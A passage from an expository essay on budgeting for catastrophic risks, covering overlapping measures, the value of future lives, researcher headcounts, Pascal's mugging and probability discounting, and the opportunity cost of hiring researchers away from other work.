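Martin and Pindyck's example of two catastrophes showed that a government can overspend if it assesses each catastrophe separately and adds up the results. The same could happen with budgets as large as Jones's. If three risks each justified spending 16% of GDP, people would have only about half their income left. On Jones's assumptions about how people value consumption, each remaining dollar would then be worth four times as much to them, so spending on the third risk might no longer be worth its cost.

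Measures against the same danger can also overlap. Shulman and Thornley give an invented example in which there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and a monitoring network would halve the second. Either measure alone would lower the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would lower it by only 0.25 more. If each cost as much as a reduction of 0.4 points is worth, each would pass a cost-benefit test on its own, but the government should buy only one.

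Overlap between measures can matter for budgets of any size, unlike Martin and Pindyck's problem. A government should therefore choose the best measure first and then reassess the others.

### Counting people who are not yet born

Most of the benefit in these calculations goes to people alive today. Shulman and Thornley estimate that living Americans would get about 80% of the years of life that their package saves. Counting future people can make the benefit much larger, and even a modest concern for them can decide whether a government should spend anything. When Jones includes one future generation as large as the present one, the best spending at baseline rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, or from nothing to about 5% in consistent units.

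The number of future lives makes a still larger difference. Newberry estimates that asteroid surveys cost about $31,600 per expected life saved, counting only the deaths that an impact would cause directly. If humanity stays on Earth and has 10¹⁴ future lives, preventing extinction costs about $18,000 per life. If humanity spreads through the Solar System, each dollar saves about 500 million lives.

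The amount a government should spend depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, even when the estimated stakes are huge. RealClearScience reports a calculation that values every present and future life at $50,000, which puts the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion and justifies spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroids, more than nine times the value of the world economy. These figures imply that an asteroid wipes out humanity every 200,000 years on average. Newberry uses a much lower risk: a one-in-1.5-million chance per century of an impact by an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide, and a 1% chance that such an impact causes extinction. At that risk, the same value of the future justifies spending about $10 billion a year.

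Shulman and Thornley think that governments shouldn't base their policy on the value of a vast future, because taking that value seriously would justify large cuts to pensions, medical care and parks for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They also warn against counting future lives to get a low cost per life saved and then comparing that cost with the limits governments set for saving present lives. They cite Matheny's paper as an example.

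They would instead count what living people are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If each American would pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. The amount might grow if more people thought about the question. In one survey they cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

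Ordinary discounting gives the far future little weight. At 7% a year, a benefit of $1 million in 100 years counts as about $1,150 today, and at 3% it counts as about $52,000. Discounting makes sense for money, which people can invest, but it is harder to defend for lives, because a death in 2126 is as bad for the person who dies as a death in 2026.

The philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection, which applies even without discounting. Preventing extinction this century secures a vast future only if humanity also survives later centuries. If the risk in every century were one in six, which is Ord's estimate of the total existential risk for this century, humanity would last about six centuries on average. Reaching Newberry's 10¹⁴ lives would take 10,000 centuries at ten billion lives per century.

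Under this assumption, removing all of this century's risk adds just one century to humanity's expected future, whether the constant risk is one in six or one in 600. When the risk is higher, removing it is more likely to prevent extinction, but the expected future that follows is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly.

The value of the future is therefore astronomical only if the risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there. That could happen if, for example, researchers found a reliable way to make advanced AI safe, which might protect people for as long as they used such systems. But someone who expects a series of dangerous new technologies should expect a shorter future and value this century's safety less. Thorstad also doubts the population estimates, which often depend on humanity filling all the space available to it, even though birth rates have fallen in most countries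 as people have become richer. None of these objections reduces the value of saving the eight billion people now alive.

### From money to researchers

One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including equipment and support staff, $310 billion would pay for 620,000 researchers, and the $33 billion budget would pay for 66,000. These figures assume that all the money goes to research and that enough trained people are available.

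The items in Shulman and Thornley's package come to about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| The Biden administration's plans against biological threats, extended to ten years | $176 billion |
| A network that tests rivers and wastewater for new pathogens | $122 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
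| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |

AI safety and governance gets about 3% of the total. Its $1 billion a year would pay for 2,000 people at $500,000 each. The whole package would pay for 64,000 at that rate, but much of the money would go to vaccines, protective equipment, testing and other things that reduce risk without employing many researchers.

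Asteroid defence needs equipment as well as researchers. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* cites a 2010 estimate that finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across and testing a way to deflect one would cost $250 million a year. That would pay for 500 researchers, but they could neither find the objects nor test a deflection without telescopes and a spacecraft.

AI safety research needs computing power as well as people. Gan recounts that in 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. A company could keep that kind of promise by giving its existing safety researchers more computing power, without hiring anyone. If each researcher needed another $1.5 million of computing a year, $310 billion would pay for 155,000 researchers instead of 620,000. Each might achieve more with the extra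 computing power, so the smaller workforce could still be the better use of the money.

Regulation costs the government relatively little, but it can impose large costs on companies and their customers. Cost-benefit analysis should include those costs even though they don't appear in a public budget. Jones has suggested a tax on GPUs, the chips that AI developers use to train and run their models, to pay for safety research. Such a tax could also slow AI development, but it would make useful AI services more expensive.

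The rule for dividing researchers between risks also works for dividing a budget between salaries, equipment and enforcement. The number of researchers depends on their share of the budget. At $500,000 a person, a $33 billion budget would employ 66,000 researchers if all of it went to research, but 16,500 if only a quarter did.

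## Pascal's mugging and whether tiny probabilities should count

The calculations so far multiply the probability of a catastrophe by its harm, so a large enough harm gives a large result no matter how small the probability is. Philosophers test this reasoning with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging.

In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and offers to bring back 100 livres the next day. Pascal puts the chance of this at about one in 1,000 and refuses. He also refuses an offer of 20,000 livres, because a mugger is much less likely to have that much. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can produce any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep his word, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to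 Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, and because Pascal always maximises expected value, he hands over the wallet.

Bostrom took the name from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to kill so many people that the number has more digits than the known universe has atoms. A few symbols are enough to define such a number. One common rule for setting a hypothesis's probability before seeing any evidence is to halve it for each extra bit (a one or a zero) needed to describe the hypothesis fully. Under this rule, adding a few symbols can make the threat vastly larger but only somewhat less likely. Yudkowsky worried that an AI system following the rule literally would let such threats override everything else.

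Let *p*(*N*) be the probability that a claim about *N* lives is true. The expected number of lives at stake is *N* × *p*(*N*). If *p*(*N*) falls at least as fast as 1/*N*, this product has an upper limit. If *p*(*N*) falls more slowly, the product can grow without limit, and for any sacrifice, some claim will be large enough to justify it. For example, if each extra zero on *N* halves the probability, each zero multiplies the expected number of lives by five, and twenty zeros multiply it by about 95 trillion.

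An institute could use the reasoning in Pascal's mugging to demand any number of researchers. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes a 2013 calculation by Bostrom that comes close to supporting such a demand. Bostrom supposes that a future civilisation could contain 10⁵² lives, and gives this figure only a 1% chance of being right. He concludes that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 100 billion times as much as a billion lives. His inputs actually multiply to 10³⁰ lives, which is ten billion times the value he states. This discrepancy makes no difference to his conclusion, which is a bad sign, because an equally large error in the probability would make no difference either.

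### What makes a gamble Pascalian

People sometimes call work on catastrophic risks a Pascal's mugging only because the stakes are very high. Yudkowsky rejected this use of the term in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) because high stakes don't make a probability low. Lewis argued that a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe isn't Pascalian either. The objection therefore applies, if at all, to one worker's much smaller chance of preventing the catastrophe.

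Suppose 1,000 researchers spend ten years working on a risk that could kill all 8 billion people, and together they lower its probability by one in 10,000. Each researcher accounts for a reduction of one in 10 million, or 800 expected lives, yet can be almost certain of making no difference. This estimate counts only people now alive, so it doesn't depend on astronomical stakes.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* assumes that mosquito nets save one life per $4,000. At that rate, the $3 million that a researcher costs over the ten years in the earlier example would save about 750 lives. The researcher has a slightly higher expected value, but anyone who gives tiny chances even a little less than their full weight should buy the nets.

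The evidence behind a probability may matter more than its size. One reply to Lewis is that a gamble is Pascalian only if its probability is extremely small and more or less made up. By that test, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction with a new telescope is not Pascalian if that figure comes from good statistics on asteroids. Lewis agrees that evidence matters but would rather lower a poorly supported estimate, by several orders of magnitude if necessary, and then take the result at face value.

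Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) shows that Pascal's mugging doesn't require magic. A mugger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. Instead of claiming magical powers, the mugger appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it, and so is harder to dismiss as a liar.

### Doubting the estimate

Holden Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that people are wrong to take rough estimates at face value. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate handles the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. By that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

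Karnofsky applies the same idea to charity. Before seeing an estimate, a donor has a view of how much good such actions usually do, which statisticians call a prior. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an estimate of *X* has an error with a standard deviation of *s*, the adjusted value is

$$\frac{X}{1+s^2}$$

An estimate of 10 becomes 8 if its error, *s*, is 0.5, but only 0.1 if *s* is 10. Since nothing supports the mugger's claim, its error is about as large as the claim, *X*. Setting *s* equal to *X* gives *X*/(*X*² + 1), or just under 1/*X*, so the offer becomes less attractive as the mugger promises more.

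The adjustment can be large for researchers too. Suppose a funder expects research posts to save 50 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and then sees the estimate of 800 lives. If the estimate's standard error is 100, the adjusted value is 425 lives. If the standard error is 800, the adjusted value is about 62 lives. Both are well below the 750 lives the nets would save.

But a bell curve is a doubtful choice of prior here. On this funder's prior, a post that truly saved 800 lives would be 7.5 standard deviations above average, which is practically impossible. The best researchers achieve many times more than the median, so a realistic prior would make such posts rare but possible, and the adjustment would be smaller. The mugger's offer also loses value only because Karnofsky's method assumes that error grows in proportion to the claim. The method gives a good reason to want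 evidence that research on a risk works, but it doesn't determine which prior a funder should start from.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different reason for doubt. Very few people can ever decide the fate of *N* others, so the chance that any given person can do so is at most about 1/*N*. If the probability falls this fast, the mugger gains nothing by threatening more people. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

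*Pascal's Muggle* describes two problems with the penalty. In its example, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) and demonstrates his powers by tearing open the sky. Someone who applies the penalty must still refuse, because no human being could take in enough evidence to overcome odds of a googolplex to one. They would also have to reject a simple, well-tested theory of physics if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

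The penalty is small at ordinary scales. Overcoming odds of eight billion to one takes about 33 bits of evidence, as much as a person gets from observing a sequence of 33 coin tosses. For a future with 10⁸⁰ lives, Yudkowsky calculates that 226 bits would be enough. The penalty therefore doesn't rule out the 1,000 researchers, as long as there is real evidence that they can reduce the risk. Yudkowsky finds the penalty unsatisfying but knows of no better rule.

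### Putting a ceiling on value

The mugger's argument also fails if value has an upper limit. Suppose *n* lives are worth *K*(1 − e^(−*n*/*K*)), where the limit *K* is equivalent to a trillion lives. A one-in-10²⁰ chance of saving 10⁴⁰ lives is then worth a hundred-millionth of a life. The value of the researcher's work in the example falls only from 800 lives to 797, because 8 billion lives is far below the limit.

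However, a ceiling on total value makes the value of work on Earth depend on what happens elsewhere. If astronomers learned that five trillion people already lived happily in distant galaxies, the total would be close to the ceiling, and the same researcher's work would be worth about five lives. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) find it implausible that good lives far away could make it unimportant to help people here.

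They also describe a choice between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10 billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10 billion years is close enough to the ceiling, the first bet is better, so one extra second of misery outweighs an enormous increase in happy life. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) shows that, if one measures the good by adding up everybody's welfare, a ceiling can even favour options that are better for no one and worse for some.

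### Ignoring small probabilities

A simpler response is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, a rule known as probability discounting. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with Kosonen, lists some proposed thresholds. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man will die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested one in 144,768 for a similar reason. The philosopher Bradley Monton, the rule's best-known recent defender, suggests one in 2 quadrillion but thinks people may reasonably choose different thresholds.

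The table applies these thresholds to the worked example and to Kosonen's estimates of what donations achieve.

| Action | Reduction in the chance of extinction | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers in the example | 1 in 10,000 | On the threshold | Counts | Counts |
| $1 billion for AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| One researcher in the example | 1 in 10 million | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
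| $10,000 for AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| $10,000 for pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| $10,000 for asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

The threshold can also determine how many researchers are hired. In the earlier example, where the risk was 1% and each doubling of the workforce removed 1% of it, the best workforce was 385,000. A ministry that judged recruits one at a time, and ignored any who lowered the risk by less than one in a million, would stop hiring at 144 researchers. With Condorcet's threshold, it would stop at about 20. With Monton's threshold, it would stop because of the cost of researchers, long before it reached the threshold.

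Yet increasing the number of researchers from 1,000 to 385,000 lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 1,200, which is above all three thresholds. The ministry would therefore reject every recruit if it assessed them one at a time, but approve the programme as a whole. Lewis makes the same point with crossing the road: looking both ways once reduces the risk very little, but a lifetime of not looking is dangerous.

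A risk can also be divided by time. The chance of extinction in a pandemic this century may be 3%, but the chance that it happens in any particular hour is tiny. A rule that ignores tiny probabilities would ignore the risk in every hour, and therefore the risk over the whole century.

Tail discounting avoids this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at either end, up to the threshold. Whether an outcome is ignored no longer depends on how finely someone describes it. Beckstead and Thomas object that the rule is absurd near the threshold, because creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one good life with a probability just above it.

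Tail discounting also leaves people open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look worthwhile but together leave them worse off for certain. Suppose a foundation ignores chances below one in a million and has applied for a licence, with a one-in-four chance of approval. If it gets the licence, it plans to build a vaccine plant with a one-in-500,000 chance of saving 10 million lives. Before the decision, the plant's overall chance of success is one in 2 million, which the foundation ignores, so it pays $100 to switch its plan to a clinic that would certainly save one life. If the application succeeds, the plant's chance rises to one in 500,000, which is above the cutoff, so the foundation pays another $100 to switch back. It has then spent $200 to end up with its original plan. If the application fails, it has spent $100 for nothing.

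The foundation could avoid the loss by foreseeing the second switch, or by making a plan and sticking to it. Kosonen examines these strategies but still considers this kind of money pump a difficult challenge for discounters. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule either remains fanatical in some cases or produces circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

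*Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to repair Monton's rule by reducing the weight of small probabilities gradually, grouping similar outcomes before applying the threshold, and judging repeated choices as a whole. It concedes that this fails for a gamble with two million equally likely outcomes, each 100 times larger than the one before, but few real choices look like that. The repaired rule would still favour much more work on catastrophic risks than people do now. But it would not fund a researcher who lowers the risk by only one in 10²⁰, even if the future were large enough to make the expected value of that work enormous.

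### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every solution to Pascal's mugging has a serious drawback. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%, and keeps going, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability to 99.9% of what it was. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living through the night.

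Someone who accepts every trade is "reckless", which is almost the same as being fanatical. Someone who refuses one is "timid", because they turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Ceilings on value and tail discounting are both timid in this sense. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

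Recklessness has problems too. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The game's expected value is infinite, so an expected-value maximiser considers it better than every prize it can give, and would exchange whatever they won for a new game. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar problem arises for all reckless theories under weak assumptions.

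They also show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite gain to any finite gain. Jacob Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that fanatics would in practice have to spend their time searching for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value. A consistent fanatic at a health ministry might have to move the ministry's pandemic staff to work on speculative physics or theology.

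Some philosophers accept fanaticism anyway. Hayden Wilkinson defends it partly by appealing to the principle that events in a distant galaxy, which nobody here can affect, shouldn't change which option is best on Earth. Wilkinson shows that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes give up either this principle or the basic principle of preferring better odds of better outcomes. Jeffrey Russell has since weakened this argument by showing that the two principles conflict once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, as in the St Petersburg game.

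Wilkinson also points out that many people make such choices, so even bets with very low odds will produce some successes if enough people make them. Zhao argues similarly in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want the option with the highest expected value chosen consistently across a long series of decisions. This reasoning works for road safety, where millions of small precautions save a predictable number of lives. It works less well for extinction, because the whole programme in the worked example has only a one-in-10,000 chance of making any difference, and nobody can repeat the century to average out the results.

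### Small chances and small changes

Tarsney describes the one-in-10-million chance as a small change in a larger probability, rather than as a lottery ticket that almost certainly wins nothing. Humanity might survive if the researcher stays at home, and might die out even if the researcher goes to work. If the risk of extinction is 1%, the researcher lowers it to 0.99999%. Neither risk is tiny, although the difference between them is. Similarly, a voter slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning, which is usually substantial already.

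Suppose a researcher lowers a 1% risk of extinction by one in 10 million. Someone who discounts tiny probabilities and considers only the difference they make will ignore that reduction. But someone who considers how the world might turn out, and uses tail discounting with a threshold of one in a million, will count it almost in full, because a 1% risk is far too likely to fall within the extreme outcomes that this method ignores.

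An asteroid extinction risk of one in 10 million might fall within the tail of worst outcomes, but only if extinction is close to the worst thing that could happen. Kosonen thinks outcomes worse than extinction, such as a world with more suffering than happiness, are likely enough to keep extinction out of that tail.

Tarsney thinks people should care about how things turn out, and about the difference they make only as a means to better outcomes. This seems right for someone who wants to save lives rather than to be the one who saved them. Tarsney adds that if history is sensitive enough to small events, every choice may have a substantial chance of causing extinction and an almost equal chance of preventing it. Everyone would then have a large probability of making a difference, and only the gap between the two chances would matter.

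The uncertain baseline also weakens the case against fanaticism. Tarsney defines anti-fanaticism as the view that rationality forbids giving up a sure gain for a small enough shift in probability, however much is at stake. This view conflicts with three modest principles: preferences don't run in circles, an option with better results in every respect is better, and any outcome could be better or worse than it is. Neither a ceiling on value nor tail discounting avoids fanaticism once the baseline is uncertain. Suppose the world will turn out either extremely good or extremely bad. If value has a ceiling and a floor, a modest sure gain adds almost nothing in either case, so a tiny shift in probability from the bad outcome to the good one can outweigh it.

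Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism take a middle view, on which it is sometimes rational to choose either option. A graduate choosing between malaria work and a one-in-10-million chance of preventing extinction might then be free to do either.

### Kosonen's asteroid

Kosonen asks whether probability discounting, if it is correct, would undermine work on extinction. In one argument that it would, the No Difference Argument, a donor has $10,000, which would save about 2.5 lives if spent on mosquito nets. If the donor gives the money to AI safety instead, either an AI catastrophe happens anyway, none would have happened anyway, or the donation prevents one. The probability that it prevents one is one in 10 billion. A donor who ignores that chance must conclude that giving to AI safety achieves nothing, and should buy the nets.

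Kosonen replies first that it is hard to state the rule behind this argument without absurd results. Suppose the rule ignores chances below a threshold just above 2%, and humanity will last another billion years unless a space programme extends that. Programme 1 gives a 3% chance of two billion years and a 2% chance of five billion. Programme 2 gives a 4% chance of two billion and a 1% chance of five billion. The programmes depend on the same events, so that Programme 1 does better in one case and equally well in all the others. But if the rule groups cases by their results, it ignores both programmes' chances of five billion years. It then ranks Programme 2 higher because it has a 4% chance of two billion years, compared with Programme 1's 3%.

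The second reply is about collective action. Suppose an asteroid will almost certainly hit Earth unless someone stops it. There are 50 million interceptors, each with a small cost to use and an independent one-in-10-million chance of success. If all the operators fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. If they all follow the rule of ignoring chances below one in a million, nobody fires and everyone dies, which is a terrible result by the rule's own standards.

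To avoid this, discounters could consider whether everyone together has a reasonable chance of making a difference, which Kosonen calls Collective Difference-Making. The operators would then fire. But the principle also restores the case for donating, because the donor is one of many people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. Kosonen estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. This assumes that the risk over the next 100 years is 0.1% and that the money removes 1% of it. If the risk were 5%, the reduction would be 1 in 2,000.

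Kosonen therefore argues that discounters must either reject the collective principle, in which case their view leads to disaster in the asteroid case, or accept it and lose the No Difference Argument. Kosonen's argument is strong against a threshold of one in a million. It is weaker against Buffon's threshold, because discounters who use it would ignore even the full $1 billion unless the risk were higher or the group larger.

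If only people now alive count, the estimate makes AI safety about three times as expensive as mosquito nets per expected life saved. One in 100,000 of 8 billion people is 80,000 expected lives, at $12,500 each. In Kosonen's comparison, which includes future people, AI safety is better if humanity can expect to last at least another 265 years. At a 5% risk, AI safety would cost $250 per expected life even without counting future people.

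People who discount tiny probabilities can consider a group's combined chance of success and still refuse to pay Pascal's mugger. If a million people each paid him, their combined chance would be no higher than one person's, because every payment depends on whether he has magical powers. Fifty million interceptors have a good combined chance because each can succeed where the others fail. Research fields can resemble either case. If 1,000 people pursue a single theory that has a one-in-10,000 chance of being relevant, hiring another 1,000 to pursue it can't raise the field's chance of success above one in 10,000. If they pursue many unrelated approaches, each new group can raise that chance. People who discount tiny probabilities should therefore care a good deal about how varied a field's work is.

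### Why consult the collective probability?

A reply to *Summary*, an online digest of Kosonen's paper, objects that a welfarist, who judges actions only by how they affect people's welfare, has no reason to consider the collective's chance. A donor can choose only their own donation, and extinction has one probability if they give and another if they don't. To calculate what everyone could achieve together, they would have to include other people's choices.

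Kosonen mentions several ways to justify the collective view. Groups might have their own reasons to act, which give each member a reason to contribute. People might be obliged to follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them. Or, under evidential decision theory, a person's choice might count as evidence of what similar people will choose, so someone who decides to act can expect others to do so too.

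The objector isn't persuaded, because a person who can't control which rules others follow may do more good by ignoring what would happen if everyone followed the same rule. The evidential argument needs a strong link between one person's choice and many others', and the objector doubts that people on Earth alone provide a strong enough link. It is also unclear who belongs to the collective. If it includes only people now alive, the asteroid problem can recur between generations. If it includes everyone who will ever live, or aliens who face asteroids of their own, discounters might never be able to ignore any small probability.

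The objection shows that a welfarist needs an extra principle to combine discounting with collective reasoning, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the researcher's work. A welfarist who maximises expected value doesn't need the collective probability, because the researcher's own options already differ by 800 expected lives. Neither does one who follows Tarsney and considers the whole range of outcomes. Only people who discount their own chance of making a difference face the problem.

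The objection also matters less for staffing than for donations. A ministry deciding whether to create 1,000 posts can choose the one-in-10,000 reduction itself, so it can use that figure without a theory of group action. The people it hires don't have to be motivated by a one-in-10-million chance either. They can take the job because it pays well or the work interests them.

### Which arguments for hiring survive

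The table compares three arguments. In the first, a ministry funds the 1,000 posts in the worked example. In the second, one person takes one of those posts to save lives. In the third, a funder creates a post because it has a one-in-10²⁰ chance of saving 10⁴⁰ future lives. The thresholds are one in a million.

| View | Fund the 1,000 posts | Take one post | One in 10²⁰ for 10⁴⁰ lives |
|---|---|---|---|
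| Fanaticism | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Ceiling of a trillion lives | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Leverage penalty | Survives with ordinary evidence | Survives with ordinary evidence | Needs much stronger evidence |
| Sceptical prior | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the evidence | Fails |
| Ignoring one's own small chance of making a difference | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Ignoring only the collective's small chance | Survives | Survives | Fails unless many independent efforts add up |
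| Tail discounting | Survives | Survives | Survives only if such a future is likely enough already |

"Survives" means that the view gives no reason to dismiss the argument. The posts could still lose to a better use of the money.

Only the sceptical prior threatens the case for the 1,000 posts, and funders can answer it with better evidence that the research works. A funder who counts only living people can therefore set the size of a field without deciding whether fanaticism is true. Someone who defends a post by appealing to 10⁴⁰ future lives usually has to settle that question, and should expect the same reasoning to support rival posts whose advocates claim 10⁵⁰.

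## What is lost when researchers leave work on more certain harms

An epidemiologist who spends a career preparing for an engineered pandemic could have worked on malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people every year. A computer scientist who studies AI takeover could have worked on biased or abusive AI systems already in use. If the pandemic never happens, which is the most likely outcome, critics can point out that people died of malaria in the meantime while the pandemic work saved no one who can be identified.

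The expected-loss calculation already includes the chance that nothing happens, but it can easily misstate the opportunity cost, which depends on how much the other cause actually loses. Crowding out means that one cause loses people, money or attention because another receives more of them. Wages and job histories are evidence about people, budgets about money, and surveys and legislative records about attention. One kind of loss can occur without the others. For example, a government might fund pandemic research with new money and leave its cancer budget unchanged, while the new pandemic laboratories hire the cancer researchers.

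### Putting the lost work into the formula

The worked example set *c*, the cost of one researcher, at ten years' salary, or $3 million. But the work the researcher gives up may be worth much more than the salary. *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era* (Noll, 2003) reports estimates that 25–75% of the benefits of research and development go to people other than the innovator. If employers pay only for the benefits they capture, the work is worth 1.3 to 4 times the salary.

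Raising *c* tenfold cuts the best workforce tenfold. The table keeps the other inputs from the worked example, including $1 million per life.

| What the researcher or the salary would otherwise achieve in ten years | *c* | Best workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Work worth the salary | $3 million | 385,000 |
| Work worth four times the salary | $12 million | 96,000 |
| Work worth ten times the salary | $30 million | 38,500 |
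| 750 lives saved | $750 million | 1,540 |

Few researchers save 750 lives themselves, but mosquito nets bought with the same $3 million would. The bottom row is therefore the right one for a donor who would otherwise buy nets, as long as there are still nets to buy at that price. On these figures, such a donor should want a field of 1,000 people to grow by about half, and should not want it to grow 385-fold. (If returns fall faster than logarithmically, *c* matters less. With an η of 2, a tenfold rise in *c* cuts the best workforce only from 19,600 to 6,200.)

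The loss can also be smaller than the value of the work, because somebody else may take the vacant post. Suppose an epidemiologist would save 100 lives over ten years in a malaria programme, and the next-best candidate would save 90. If the epidemiologist leaves and the other candidate takes over, the programme saves ten fewer lives. If that candidate gives up a post in which they would have saved 20 lives, and nobody fills it, the total loss is 30 lives. The loss could reach the full 100 only if the malaria programme can't find anyone else, and even then it can spend the unused salary on something useful.

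What researchers would otherwise do also depends on their field. Someone who leaves AI safety is more likely to join a technology company than a malaria programme, so hiring them for safety research mostly takes them away from commercial products. If that commercial work would have made dangerous systems arrive sooner, the world might even be better off without it.

### When new money raises wages

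Training a scientist takes years, so a funder who wants more scientists quickly has to compete for people who already have the skills. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used wage survey data and found that US federal R&D spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in defence-related jobs such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such increase, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, so a general boom in engineers' pay is a less likely explanation.

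Most R&D spending goes to salaries, so part of the extra money bought the same work at a higher price. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30–50% too high. If so, a budget that seemed large enough for 1,000 researchers' worth of extra work would pay for only about 670 to 770. Higher salaries also affect firms without government money. When federal projects push up the pay of electrical engineers, computer manufacturers must either match it or do less research.

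Higher pay should eventually attract more people into science, but students have to believe it will last. Noll thought that a student in 1950 had better reason to expect a long Cold War than a student in 2002 had to expect decades of antiterrorism research. By the 1990s, there were also about 50% more undergraduates who wanted to major in science and engineering than American universities could take. A field that hopes to add thousands of researchers without taking them from other work may therefore have to pay for their training and promise funding for many years.

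### What doubling a research budget bought

The budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) puts the real increase at 76% using consumer prices, but 66% using the price of biomedical research, which rose faster. By 2003 the NIH was making 47% more awards a year than in the mid-1990s, and the average grant was 23% larger after inflation, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015).

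It is less clear that scientists discovered more. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing steadily after 1999, and the share of the country's scientific papers that were in biology and medicine did not rise. Freeman and Van Reenen caution that nobody knows what would have happened without the money, and that counting papers misses any improvement in quality.

Hur and colleagues used surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003 to study postdocs, who hold a doctorate and work in temporary research posts. After the funding increase, postdocs stayed in these posts longer but published no more on average. Permanent residents from abroad did publish more, while American citizens only stayed longer. The last survey came at the end of the doubling in funding, so some of the resulting work had probably not yet been published.

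Much of the growth in postdocs came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also trained abroad. This made it easier for the NIH to expand without taking researchers from other American laboratories. But a worldwide estimate of the loss has to include the work those scientists would have done in the countries they left.

The budget then stopped growing, and by 2007 it was 6.6% lower in real terms than in 2004. Among scientists applying for their first major NIH grant, the success rate fell from 20.5% in 2003 to 14.7% in 2006. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that new awards fell by 20% over those years, while applications increased because scientists who feared losing their laboratories wrote more proposals. Some of the people the boom had drawn into research then spent their time competing for money. Sampat (2024), in *Doubling Down*, calls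 the effects of the whole episode "mixed, at best".

Freeman and Van Reenen mainly blame the speed of the increase. If the disruption from hiring rises with the square of the number of people hired in a year, hiring 1,000 people in one year causes five times as much disruption as hiring 200 a year for five years. This is a good argument for growing a field steadily when a danger is decades away. If the danger may come within three years, a funder may have to accept the disruption.

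### Too many people on the attractive problems

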